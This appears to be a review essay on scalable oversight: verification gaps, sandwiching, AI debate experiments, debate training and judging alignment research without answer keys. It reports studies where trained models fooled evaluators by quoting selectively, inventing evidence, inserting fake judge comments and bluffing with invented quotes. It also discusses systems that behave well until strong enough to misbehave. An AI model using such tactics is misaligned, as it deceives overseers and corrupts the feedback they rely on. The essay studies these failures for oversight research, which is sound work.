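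Choosing among several attempts, using either the model's own judgement or its written criticisms, gave better results than a single attempt, except when the model couldn't do the task at all. The model's judgement worked better than its criticisms for summaries and for 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in NP, while the criticisms worked better for adding six-digit numbers and for a reading test. On summaries, the gap between what a model could judge and what it could put into words did not appear to shrink as models got larger.

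This gap is a problem for recursive reward modeling, since a user can check a specific criticism but not a verdict given without reasons. It might overstate what the models knew, because a model could judge a summary by its writing style without having found any flaw. Saunders and colleagues also warn that helping with an evaluation may be as hard as the original task. For example, a question about climate policy may lead to one about economics, which depends on the effects of climate change.

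The clearest large gap between checking and producing comes from Hamiltonian cycles, the round trips that Leike and colleagues used as their example of an NP problem. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of reward model to prefer valid trips to invalid ones. On new networks, the models preferred the valid trip 98.0% and 99.3% of the time. The more accurate kind can also generate trips, but it produced no valid ones. The models only had to choose between valid and invalid trips, and nobody had optimised the trips to fool them.

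Facts are different, because a model usually recalls them instead of working them out. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and taught them to eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it. After later training on unrelated material, they retained recognition better than production. When the researchers replaced an answer with a new one, the models began to produce the new answer but often continued to accept the old one.

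Davidson and colleagues found a similar gap in commercial models. When they asked GPT 5.4 for the scores of basketball games from 2013, it was right 50% of the time. When they asked it to check scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. If two friends disagree about a score, one of them is right, and they ask the model to check each claim, it accepts only the correct claim in 70% of cases, only the wrong one in 2.4%, both in about 10%, and neither in the rest.

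These percentages make checking look better than it is, because random guessing would judge about half of the claims correctly but would almost never produce an exact score. The value of a check also depends on how many claims are false. If nine in ten proposed scores were correct, GPT 5.4 would judge 80.8% of the proposed scores correctly, while someone who accepted every score would be right 90% of the time. The experiment also measures what a model can check from memory, whereas a person with access to the league's records could check a score in a minute.

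There is also a gap between checking and producing in creative writing. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), two small models wrote several stories for each prompt and chose their own favourite. The chosen stories usually beat single attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of stories. The final judge was another model, GPT-5.2, so this shows that the small models could predict its judgements, which may differ from a human reader's.

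### Factoring and machine-checked proofs

RSA-896 is the simplest evidence for Leike's side, since anyone can confirm the factors without trusting Claude, Stephen Weis or the software they used. The gap between factoring and checking also widens as the numbers grow. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, notes that recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, though checking them still takes a split second. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives more everyday examples, such as sudoku and a website like Instagram. A team of engineers needs years to build such a site, but anyone can quickly see that it works. The website is a less convincing example, because seeing that photographs load doesn't show whether the passwords are safe.

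Machine-checked proofs can make checking easier than producing even for work that people found very hard to check. In 2012, a team led by the computer scientist Georges Gonthier completed a machine-checked proof of the odd order theorem, a major early step in classifying the basic building blocks of finite symmetries. Walter Feit and John Thompson's original 1963 proof fills 255 pages. The formal version took about six years to write, but a computer can now check it without human help.

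A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It is equally reliable whether or not the author is honest, and however long the proof is. So for a supervisor with such a program, a 255-page proof can be easier to check than a ten-page essay.

The checker can't verify that the formal statement is the one people meant. If a definition is wrong, it could accept a valid proof of a different theorem. In mathematics, someone still has to read the definitions and the statement, but they are far shorter than the proof.

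With software, stating the requirements can be the hard part. Suppose a customer asks for a program that sorts lists and requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. The customer must also specify that the output contains exactly the same items as the input, and real programs have many more such requirements. A comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* argues that writing them all in a formal language can take as much work as writing the code. It also gives the hypothetical example of a formal proof that a certain fridge is the best choice for a shopper, who couldn't tell whether the proof's assumptions about their values were correct.

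### The same checkers before and after training

Human evaluators provide the best evidence on answers optimised to pass a check. In Wen and colleagues' study, people judged a model's work before and after RLHF under the same time limits. The model's real accuracy barely changed, but the evaluators made more mistakes:

| Task | Wrong judgments before RLHF | Wrong judgments after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
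| Reading questions, reward model built for the task | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading questions, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Each reading question had two possible answers, so the evaluators' accuracy after RLHF in the first row was worse than the 50% expected from guessing. They also approved wrong answers with more confidence. The trained model had learned to quote selectively, invent evidence and write less readable programs. The tasks were no harder than before, so the size of a verification gap depends on how the answer was produced as well as on the task.

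Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activations. It had almost perfectly identified a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code on cue, but here it did no better than chance. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar side effect of RLHF. The share of answers with the evaluator's top rating rose above 80%, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language became more common on the Marketplace benchmark.

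Other things besides rewarding approval can make errors harder to find. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (Pang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer questions about images. Each statement went to five volunteers, who had 20 seconds to judge whether it matched the picture. The researchers called an error obvious if at least four of the five judged it correctly. They called it elusive if at most two did, or if three did but the median response took more than 12 seconds. Calling a cloudy sky clear was an obvious error, while calling a boat wooden was an elusive one.

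The models were then trained with rewards for correct answers, so persuading a human rater did not raise their reward. In the smallest model, this removed 53% of the mistakes on questions about obvious errors but only 23% on questions about elusive ones. The model made fewer mistakes overall, but a larger share of the remaining mistakes were the kind people miss, so even an honest system can become harder to check as it improves.

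Pang and colleagues reduced this imbalance by penalizing mistakes more heavily on questions that people had judged poorly. The smallest model then made 36% fewer mistakes on the elusive questions and 55% fewer on the obvious ones. The method requires correct answers and a record of where people go wrong, which developers can collect for photographs but not for research that nobody can yet judge.

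AI criticism also helps, but only partly. Saunders and colleagues asked people to write summaries with a deliberate flaw that would be hard to detect. Other people, with no time limit, found the flaw 27% of the time unaided and 45% of the time when they could read a model's criticisms. That model was from 2022. Current models would probably find more flaws, but they could also hide flaws better.

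Model judges can be fooled too. When Motwani and colleagues trained a story-writing model against a fixed list of criteria, its training score rose steadily while its stories showed no consistent improvement. Gains lasted longer when they introduced the criteria one at a time and had the judge compare stories instead of scoring them. People preferred the resulting stories to those of the original model 70.5% of the time.

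### Where the gap is large, absent or reversed

Leike and colleagues state their assumption about evaluation as a claim about tasks. It makes more sense as a claim about a task, a checker and an author, because changing any of the three can change whether checking is easier than producing.

| Task | What the checker has | Checking compared with producing |
|---|---|---|
| Factoring a large number | The proposed factors | Far easier |
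| Proving a theorem | A formal proof, a proof checker and an agreed statement | Far easier |
| Finding a security flaw | The faulty line and a working attack | Far easier |
| Answering an exam question | The same model's knowledge, and no answer key | About as hard on the strict score |
| Writing a secure program | The code alone, from a possibly hostile author | Often harder |
| Writing a program that stops | An arbitrary program, with no proof | Harder, and impossible in general |

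The first three rows favor recursive reward modeling and debate, since both aim to give people findings they can confirm. Wentworth is right about the last two rows, where the checker has to rule out every possible problem. The dispute about AI research depends on whether assistants or opposing debaters can turn most of its questions into ones like those in the first three rows.

An experiment could test this for one kind of work by measuring how long producing and checking take at the same level of reliability. In Wen and colleagues' study, students spent at most ten minutes checking each program, but they were wrong 45.7% of the time when the model had been trained with RLHF, so ten minutes was not enough for a reliable check. Software security would be a good place to start, because a working attack proves that a flaw exists. Researchers could hide known flaws in programs, then compare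 the hours programmers need to write a secure program 95% of the time with the hours similar programmers need to judge someone else's program equally reliably.

They would then repeat the checks, with and without an AI critic, on programs from a model trained to get flaws past those same people, and move on to larger programs. If checking hours grew more slowly than writing hours, even against the trained model, Leike's claim would hold for that kind of work. Wentworth's claim would hold if checking came to take more hours than writing despite the critic's help.

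## Does AI help supply missing facts or missing ability?

An AI critic that names the faulty line in a program gives the supervisor a fact to check. If the critic instead gives a ten-step argument that the program is unsafe, the supervisor must also be able to follow the argument. Experiments can show which kind of help works, as long as the researchers know the right answers and the supervisors don't.

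### Sandwiching

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed such an experiment in 2021 and called it *sandwiching*, because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. Bowman and colleagues give her example of medical advice. A language model's training data includes far more medical research than any doctor has read, along with plenty of debunked research and uninformed opinion. People with no medical training try to get reliable advice from the model without asking a doctor or consulting medical literature. Doctors only mark the results at the end. If the results are poor, the researchers change the method and start again. They are looking for a method that works on the first attempt, because they could trust only such a method on questions that no doctor can mark.

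In 2022, Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version. They used answer keys instead of experts and let people chat with the model but not retrain it. One group answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection drawn largely from school, university and professional exams. Another answered questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes for a story that normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read.

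| | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best result | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, or people with unlimited time (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People and model together did better than either alone, but the evidence comes from only four people per task. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each group who scored so well unaided (84% and 89%) that the model could add little. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which no real supervisor would. Even so, the four people's combined answers to exam questions were wrong 19% of the time at the highest confidence level.

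### Two gaps in one definition

Bowman and colleagues' non-experts lack "some crucial skills or knowledge", and missing skills require different help from missing knowledge. A judge with an *information gap* would answer correctly after seeing the missing facts, while a judge with an *ability gap* has the facts and still can't work out the answer. For example, when deciding whether a dose of medicine is safe for a child, a pharmacist who doesn't know the child's weight only needs to be told it, but a layperson could have the child's full medical record and still not know how to use it.

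In the story task, people had the text but no time to read it, so the model mainly saved them time. The exam questions could require both knowledge and reasoning. Participants' notes suggest that the model supplied the knowledge and the participants supplied much of the reasoning, since they learned to trust its facts and distrust its long chains of argument. Someone supervising a model that reasons better than people do would instead have to rely on the model for much of the reasoning.

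### Debates about a story the judge can't read

Early debate experiments deliberately gave debaters information that judges lacked. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked human judges to choose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story they had not read. The debaters, mostly students from New York University's debating team, could read the full story and show the judge short quotes, which the software verified.

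The baseline was consultancy, in which a single consultant argued for one answer and the judge asked questions. The consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, although the average debate revealed only 3.5% of the story.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with language models as debaters and both people and models as judges. The last column of the table shows how well a judge does, or is estimated to do, after reading the story.

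| Judge and debaters | No help | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people (Michael and colleagues) | About 50% | 74% | 84% | About 92.5% |
| People judging GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | About 50% | 80% | 78% | About 92.5% |
| People judging GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% |
| GPT-4 Turbo judging itself (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

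With debate, Khan and colleagues' human judges did almost as well as people who had read the story. But the last column shows that the judges had no trouble with the questions once they had the text. Khan and colleagues say their strong and weak participants differed only in access to information, and Michael and colleagues say they tested a "limited notion of expertise gap".

The certified quotes probably matter a great deal, because neither debater can fake them. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater could invent a different story. The quotes are also easy to understand. If a character says she has never been to Mars, the judge needs no special skill to see that she can't have grown up there.

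Consultancy did about as well as debate when GPT-4 argued, because GPT-4 argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. Judges chose correctly 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer, but only 60% when a person did. Khan and colleagues made their models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one most likely to win. Judges then became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies.

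*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a later study of ordinary conversation, suggests that models have become good enough for this to matter. It reports that when people started with little confidence, a single AI was as persuasive arguing for false claims as for true ones. People who were already confident of the truth were harder to mislead, but a supervisor who needs help seldom has that confidence at the start.

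### When the judge can see everything

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether debate still helps when the judge sees the same material as the debaters. They used nine sets of two-option questions. In three sets, only the debaters could read an article related to the question. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini Pro 1.5 debated, and four models of varying strength judged.

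Debate beat consultancy on all three types of task, but that comparison favors debate because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A stricter test is whether the judge does better with a debate than when answering alone.

| Judge | Hidden article | Text questions with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better than alone | Worse than alone |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
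| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse than alone |

On questions with images, the difference was also too small to distinguish from chance. Every judge, including the weakest, did better when given the hidden article than with a debate. So in 2024 the evidence favoured debate mainly as a way of passing on facts, though giving the judge the source was more efficient.

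Kenton and colleagues offer another explanation for the weak results. Developers train models to answer questions directly, so judging a debate may be an unfamiliar task, and some training in it might help. They also argue that future tests should include gaps in reasoning and other skills, since AI systems will probably surpass people in many ways besides knowledge.

Average accuracy can also hide whether a judge catches the model's errors, which matters for training. In another part of the study, the consultant defended the answer it picked as correct. On the text questions with nothing hidden, that answer was right 84% of the time. Out of 100 such questions, a judge who always agreed would be right on 84 and catch none of the 16 errors. A judge who caught eight of those errors but wrongly rejected eight good answers would also score 84%, but only this judge's decisions could teach the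 model about its mistakes.

With a consultant, Kenton and colleagues' judges behaved more like the first of these, believing it about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued back, they rejected somewhat more correct answers and many more wrong ones.

### Turning a missing ability into a missing fact

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigates when debate helps a judge that can see everything. A strong model solved a problem and argued for its solution. A second copy of the model acted as critic, saying whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The baseline was a fairer form of consultancy, with no critic but with the solver still arguing for an answer it had chosen itself. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require working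 out the rule that changes one grid into another.

The researchers scored judges by *macro-F1*, which averages a judge's score for identifying correct solutions with their score for identifying incorrect ones. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge who approves all 100 has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of about 41%.

| Debater and judge | Problems each solves alone | Change in judge's macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checks for itself: without critic, with critic |
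|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B (code) | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |

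Debate helped in three of the five pairings. On the programming tasks, the difference in solving ability between debater and judge doesn't explain which pairings benefited. The debater's solve rate was 8.5 percentage points higher than the judge's in the pairing that benefited, and 8.7 and 13.2 points higher in the two that didn't.

The critic's advantage over the unaided judge in telling right solutions from wrong ones was a better guide. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic had almost no such advantage. The judges in those pairings also became less careful once a critic had spoken. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts, in the transcripts the researchers reviewed, for which the judge worked through the problem itself. For gpt-oss-20B, this share fell from 82% to 31% with a critic, and the judge mostly summarised what the critic had said.

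In the successful pairings, the critic gave the judge something it could test, such as an input that makes a program fail. The judge then needed only a fact that the critic could supply, instead of an ability it lacked. This is the most promising way for AI assistance to make up for missing ability, but it works only if the judge is able to run the test.

The study is too small to settle the question. The critic had no advantage in the same two pairings where the judge did no checking, so nobody can tell which caused the failure. The gain for the larger Qwen models also fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

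The critic's opening statement produced almost all of the improvement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. So the result supports recursive reward modeling about as much as debate, since both use an AI system to point out faults. It doesn't show that the judge benefits from hearing the two sides answer each other.

### People judging unfamiliar facts

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues again used human judges, this time without giving the debaters a text to quote. They recruited 507 people online and asked about ten scientific and technological topics, such as mirror-image molecules and supersonic aircraft.

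Participants chose which of two statements was true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. One pair of statements concerned US policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement said that the country had banned these flights, which held back an existing market. The false one said that it had paid for exploratory research and then decided the flights weren't viable.

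Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. The percentages fit a rise from 38 to 53 correct answers among 92 people in the debate group, and a drop from 41 to 39 among 80 people in the consultancy group.

The rise with debate was statistically significant, but the debate group had started unusually low. People who guess and get 41.3% right will tend to move towards 50% if they guess again. With groups of this size, the difference between the final scores of 57.6% and 48.8% could also be due to chance. People in a separate group went from 52.0% to 63.0% after reading a debate, before they discussed the question with others. That change was not significant after correction for multiple tests, but it makes a small real benefit more likely.

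Participants in Carro and colleagues' study reached a final accuracy of 57.6%, far below the 88% in Khan and colleagues' study. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the questions and debaters were different, but the gap is what one would expect if judges' accuracy depends heavily on certified quotes. Carro and colleagues' participants had no such quotes and had to decide which of two unsupported accounts sounded more plausible.

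*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) similarly reports that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately with debate than with consultancy, whether their views were mainstream or sceptical. Consultancy also made people with mainstream views more confident even when they stayed wrong.

Models gained less as judges in Carro and colleagues' study. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a change that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The larger models probably knew most of the facts already, so debate added little information and exposed them to a well-argued case for the wrong answer.

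That explanation is plausible, but people and models differ in more than what they know. The researchers also ran versions in which they told models to start from a true or a false general belief. In these versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1%. The researchers told the model both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to revise it if the debate gave good reasons, so the improvement may reflect how the model balanced those two instructions.

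Irving and colleagues suggested using several judges to reduce mistakes. When Carro and colleagues combined people's answers, weighting them by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Adding more model judges brought no reliable gain. In panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, judges in the minority gave up correct views more often than they corrected wrong ones.

### Debate as training

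The experiments so far used debate only to help a judge decide. When debate also trains the debaters, as Irving and colleagues intended, the debaters can learn what misleads a particular judge. Developers call this *reward hacking*, which means that a model earns more reward without doing the task better.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested the full proposal on competition-style mathematics. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model replaces the human rater. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote solutions, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged them. The judge saw each solution in full, so it lacked ability rather than information. When asked to solve the problems itself, it solved 66.7% of them. The researchers knew all the answers but used them only to measure progress.

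With no critic, the model soon learned to deceive the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It inserted comments that appeared to come from the judge, used an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included fake comments from the judge.

In the debate version, the same model also trained as a critic, which earned whatever share of the reward the solver lost. If six of eight votes from the judge favoured the solver, the solver got 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Debate closed 45% of the gap between training on ordinary AI feedback and training on correct answers. Weak-to-strong experiments measure a different gap, which starts from the supervisor's own performance.

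The gain was only two percentage points, but accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of collapsing. That makes debate much safer to use on tasks without an answer key, where developers can't tell when to stop training.

The result depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge tended to favour longer text. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them. They contrast their result with a study by Wells and colleagues on easier mathematics, in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

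The researchers exposed more of the ability gap when they weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic then relied on bluffing, often inventing quotes from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply to the critic undid much of the damage. The extra round had not helped the stronger judge, which suggests that back-and-forth argument is most useful when the judge can't check much alone.

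In a further test, the researchers used the correct answers to reward the critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whether by defending a solution or attacking it. The critic improved slowly. In a separate run it had learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones quite well, so its main difficulty was persuading the judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, compared two possible causes of such failures, the judge's capability and its distance from the model being trained, but could not fully separate them.

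### The missing experiment

In most of these studies, people judged questions for which they lacked facts or time, while models judged questions for which they lacked ability. Few experiments have measured how well people do when they have every relevant fact but still can't follow the reasoning, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant to address. Barnes and Christiano's physics debates came close to measuring this, but they were mainly meant to find and fix weaknesses in the debate rules.

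The tasks are also short, and the need for known answers restricts them to exam questions, stories, puzzles and small programs. None of the debate experiments here asked a judge to assess a month of an agent's work or a proposal whose results will take years to appear. When an answer is known, somebody can probably explain the solution clearly, which may not be true of an AI system's own discoveries.

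Comparing results across studies can't fill these gaps, because the judges, debaters and questions all differ between studies. A better experiment would vary one kind of difficulty, keep everything else the same, and measure how much debate improves on the judge's unaided accuracy each time.

| What the researchers vary | What stays the same | Kind of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the judge has a sheet with all the relevant facts | Judge, question, time | Missing facts |
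| Whether the judge is a layperson or a chemist | Fact sheet, question, time | Missing ability |
| Whether the judge has five minutes or an hour with a long report | Judge, report, question | Reading time |
| Whether a route-finding puzzle has 10 towns or 40 | Judge, time, rules | Computational difficulty |
| Whether a "yes" to that puzzle comes with the route | Judge, puzzle, time | Verification gap |

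Suppose laypeople answer graduate chemistry questions with and without the fact sheet. Debate is supplying facts if it helps them only when they don't have the sheet, and something closer to ability if it helps just as much when they do. Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study made a rough version of this comparison by using one set of difficult science questions both with and without a hidden article. But the article explained the answer, so it supplied reasoning as well as facts.

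The experiment would have to be large. Researchers would need roughly 700 judgments in each of four groups (fact sheet and debate, fact sheet only, debate only, and neither) to have an 80% chance of detecting that the sheet changes the benefit of debate by ten percentage points, when accuracy is around 60% to 70%. The first row of the table would therefore require about 2,800 judgments, more than five times the number of people in Carro and colleagues' whole study.

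A follow-up question could show whether the judge had learned to reason about the subject. For example, after a debate about why one acid is stronger than another, the judge would compare two different acids without help. A judge who had only learned a fact about the first pair would do no better than before. Carro and colleagues tried something similar by asking some people about a related statement after the debate. They got 58.4% right, which was not significantly better than guessing, but the questions tested knowledge of events more than reasoning. Chemistry or programming questions would test reasoning better, because the judge could have all the facts and still need to know how to use them.

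## Do the arguments survive when there is no agreed standard?

Researchers need an answer key to count how often a judge is right. For some of the work developers most want to hand to AI systems, nobody can write one. The main example is research on AI alignment, which has to produce an estimate of whether the next system is safe to release. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people judge such work badly, and that choosing better judges or improving review procedures probably won't be enough.

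### Fuzzy tasks that people judge well

Bowkis and colleagues take the contrast between crisp and fuzzy tasks from a 2024 essay by Jan Leike and treat it as a spectrum. Many fuzzy tasks, such as spotting a bus in a picture, are not a problem because people agree on the answers and a model can learn from their labels. Leike and colleagues generalise from cases like this in their Assumption 1, that a model can learn what a user wants accurately enough from feedback. Bowkis and colleagues add that models write well because people give reliable feedback on writing. Success at writing is therefore weak evidence about how models will do on fuzzy tasks that people judge badly.

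*Hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, as the same authors define them, lack clear criteria, and human judgement of them is systematically flawed. If the errors were random, adding raters would fix them. When each of 101 raters has an independent 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but when each has a 60% chance of falling for the same misconception, the majority is wrong about as often. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light waves, and polling more of them would not have corrected the error.

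Disagreement does no harm when the judge's own preferences are the standard. In Irving and colleagues' holiday example, one traveller may prefer Alaska and another Bali without either being mistaken. Leike and colleagues likewise align an agent with a single user and leave aside whose preferences should count. A safety assessment is different. It is unclear how to weigh the evidence, but the system either is or isn't covertly pursuing its own goals, so a judge can be satisfied with a wrong answer.

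Work that looks crisp can also require fuzzy judgements. An AI agent that searches another model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and how to read the result. *Benchmarking real work* (2026) warns that benchmarks include too few fuzzy tasks and so may overstate what models can do on long projects.

### Three kinds of research

In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by the means people have of evaluating it.

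| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Examples | How well they have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | One measured quantity | Reducing a model's error in predicting text | Easiest to evaluate |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and formal methods such as proof | Biology, physics | Fairly well, with broad agreement among experts |
| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Philosophy, forecasting the distant future | Poorly, with lasting disagreement |

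Carlsmith puts the 2018 papers on debate and recursive reward modeling in the third row because nobody could yet test the proposals properly. He considers much of today's alignment research normal science, and is reasonably optimistic that people can evaluate it well enough to automate it. The automated researchers could then run huge numbers of experiments on oversight methods and on what happens inside models, which would help people evaluate the conceptual work too. This is a serious reply to Bowkis and colleagues, but it depends partly on lessons from testable subjects applying to untestable ones. Carlsmith also accepts that turning the evidence into an overall safety case is partly conceptual.

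A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* objected that normal science depends on conceptual work too. The commenter had found two figures for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemical signals, about one millisecond and about ten. Repeating the experiments would only reproduce both figures. Somebody has to suspect that one experiment measured something else, such as how fast the chemical leaves the gap between cells.

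Carlsmith replied that his categories depend on how people can evaluate a claim, whatever kind of thinking produced it. Once someone suggests the explanation, further experiments can probably test it. By this standard, even Einstein's relativity isn't conceptual research. The commenter answered that people can usually check a missing idea once an AI supplies it, but can't check the AI's claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith's definition survives this objection, but his optimism should be qualified, because a field can be good at testing explanations and still go for years without anyone proposing the right one.

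### Outcomes that are unsafe to wait for

Physicists eventually abandoned the aether, after Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiments and Einstein's 1905 theory. Bowkis and colleagues credit much of the success of science to this kind of correction, which works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. An error in a safety assessment might be corrected only after developers had released a dangerous system.

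In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Charlie Griffin (2026) describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. For example, giving a drug to patients shows whether it works but may kill them, while testing it in a dish is safe but the result may not carry over to patients. For an AI system meant to make money, developers can use intermediate steps, rewarding it for profits in a simulated trading account, then a real account, then a real company. Success at even a fuzzy task, such as writing a good document about company culture, might eventually affect profits.

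Griffin doubts that alignment research has steps like these. Nobody can release a misaligned superintelligence, watch the catastrophe and then adjust the training, because the catastrophe is the harm the training is meant to prevent. This problem differs from the delay before a new gene affects an ecosystem, since a dangerous system might reveal itself within a day of release.

One reply to Griffin was that AI has advanced quickly but continuously, with smaller gaps between releases, so each release provides evidence about a system only slightly weaker than the next. This evidence helps if dangerous tendencies first appear in a mild form, in systems too weak to do much damage. It wouldn't help with a system that behaves well until it is strong enough to misbehave.

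### Splitting a disputed judgement

Bowkis and colleagues have two objections to splitting a task that nobody can score as a whole into parts that people can score. The first is that some of the parts will still need disputed judgement. For example, an assessor may have to decide how much an experiment on a *model organism* (a model that researchers have deliberately given some bad trait) reveals about a different system. Experts may disagree about this, but debate, recursive reward modeling and iterated amplification all assume that one person can answer each sub-question clearly and correctly.

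Bowkis and colleagues grant that splitting is still useful if people judge each part more reliably than the whole, but say that nobody knows how often this holds in alignment research. Even when it holds, the benefit depends on how many parts must be judged correctly for the verdict to be right. Suppose people judge the whole question correctly 60% of the time and each of five parts correctly 85% of the time, with independent errors. If all five judgements must be right, the verdict is correct only 44% of the time, which is worse than judging the question whole. If a majority is enough, the verdict is correct 97% of the time.

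Doubly-efficient debate handles disagreement by estimating what share of people would see a flaw. This works for predicting opinion, but if most people share a misconception, an accurate estimate of their opinion reproduces it.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Hilton and Irving, 2025) proposes a debate that tolerates some human error in unknown places. One debater, Bob, may overrule people's answers on a small share of questions, say 2%, and the other, Alice, must still win. If both have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her claim would survive that share of errors.

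The 2% error rate has to refer to some collection of questions. People might be wrong about only 2% of the questions they normally meet, while trained debaters steer most debates towards those questions. A commenter also asked how anyone could measure the error rate without knowing the right answers. One answer was to compare ordinary judges with larger, more expert teams that have more time. Another was to raise the tolerance until the method stops producing useful work, then lower it slightly. That would base the tolerance on what keeps the method useful, so it may be lower than people's actual error rate.

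### Ten studies that share an assumption

The second objection is about recombining the answers. Bowkis and colleagues illustrate it with ten reassuring papers that share an assumption nobody has noticed. They give no figures, but a simple calculation shows how large the mistake can be.

Suppose an assessor starts with even odds that a new system is covertly pursuing its own goals, and that each study is twice as likely to give a reassuring result if the system is safe as if it is dangerous. Each independent reassuring result then halves the odds of danger. After ten such results, the odds are 1 to 1,024, a risk of about 0.1%.

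Suppose that all ten studies depend on the system behaving in tests as it would after release, and that there is a 10% chance it does not. In that case, a dangerous system passes every test as easily as a safe one, so the results are no evidence of safety. The odds of danger are then 0.9 × 1/1,024 + 0.1, or about 0.101 to 1. That is a risk of 9.2%, roughly 94 times what it would be if the assumption were certain to hold.

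| Reassuring studies | Risk if the assessor treats them as independent | Risk with a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 35.5% |
| 3 | 11.1% | 17.5% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 11.4% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 9.1% |

More studies of the same kind cannot bring the risk below 9.1%, but one equally strong study that didn't rely on the assumption would cut it from 9.2% to 4.8%. All ten papers can be correct given their assumption, so an assessor who checks them one at a time will find nothing wrong.

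The result depends almost entirely on the 10% chance of a false assumption, which is itself a fuzzy judgement. Two experts who read the same ten papers but put that chance at 1% and 30% would arrive at risks of 1.1% and 23%.

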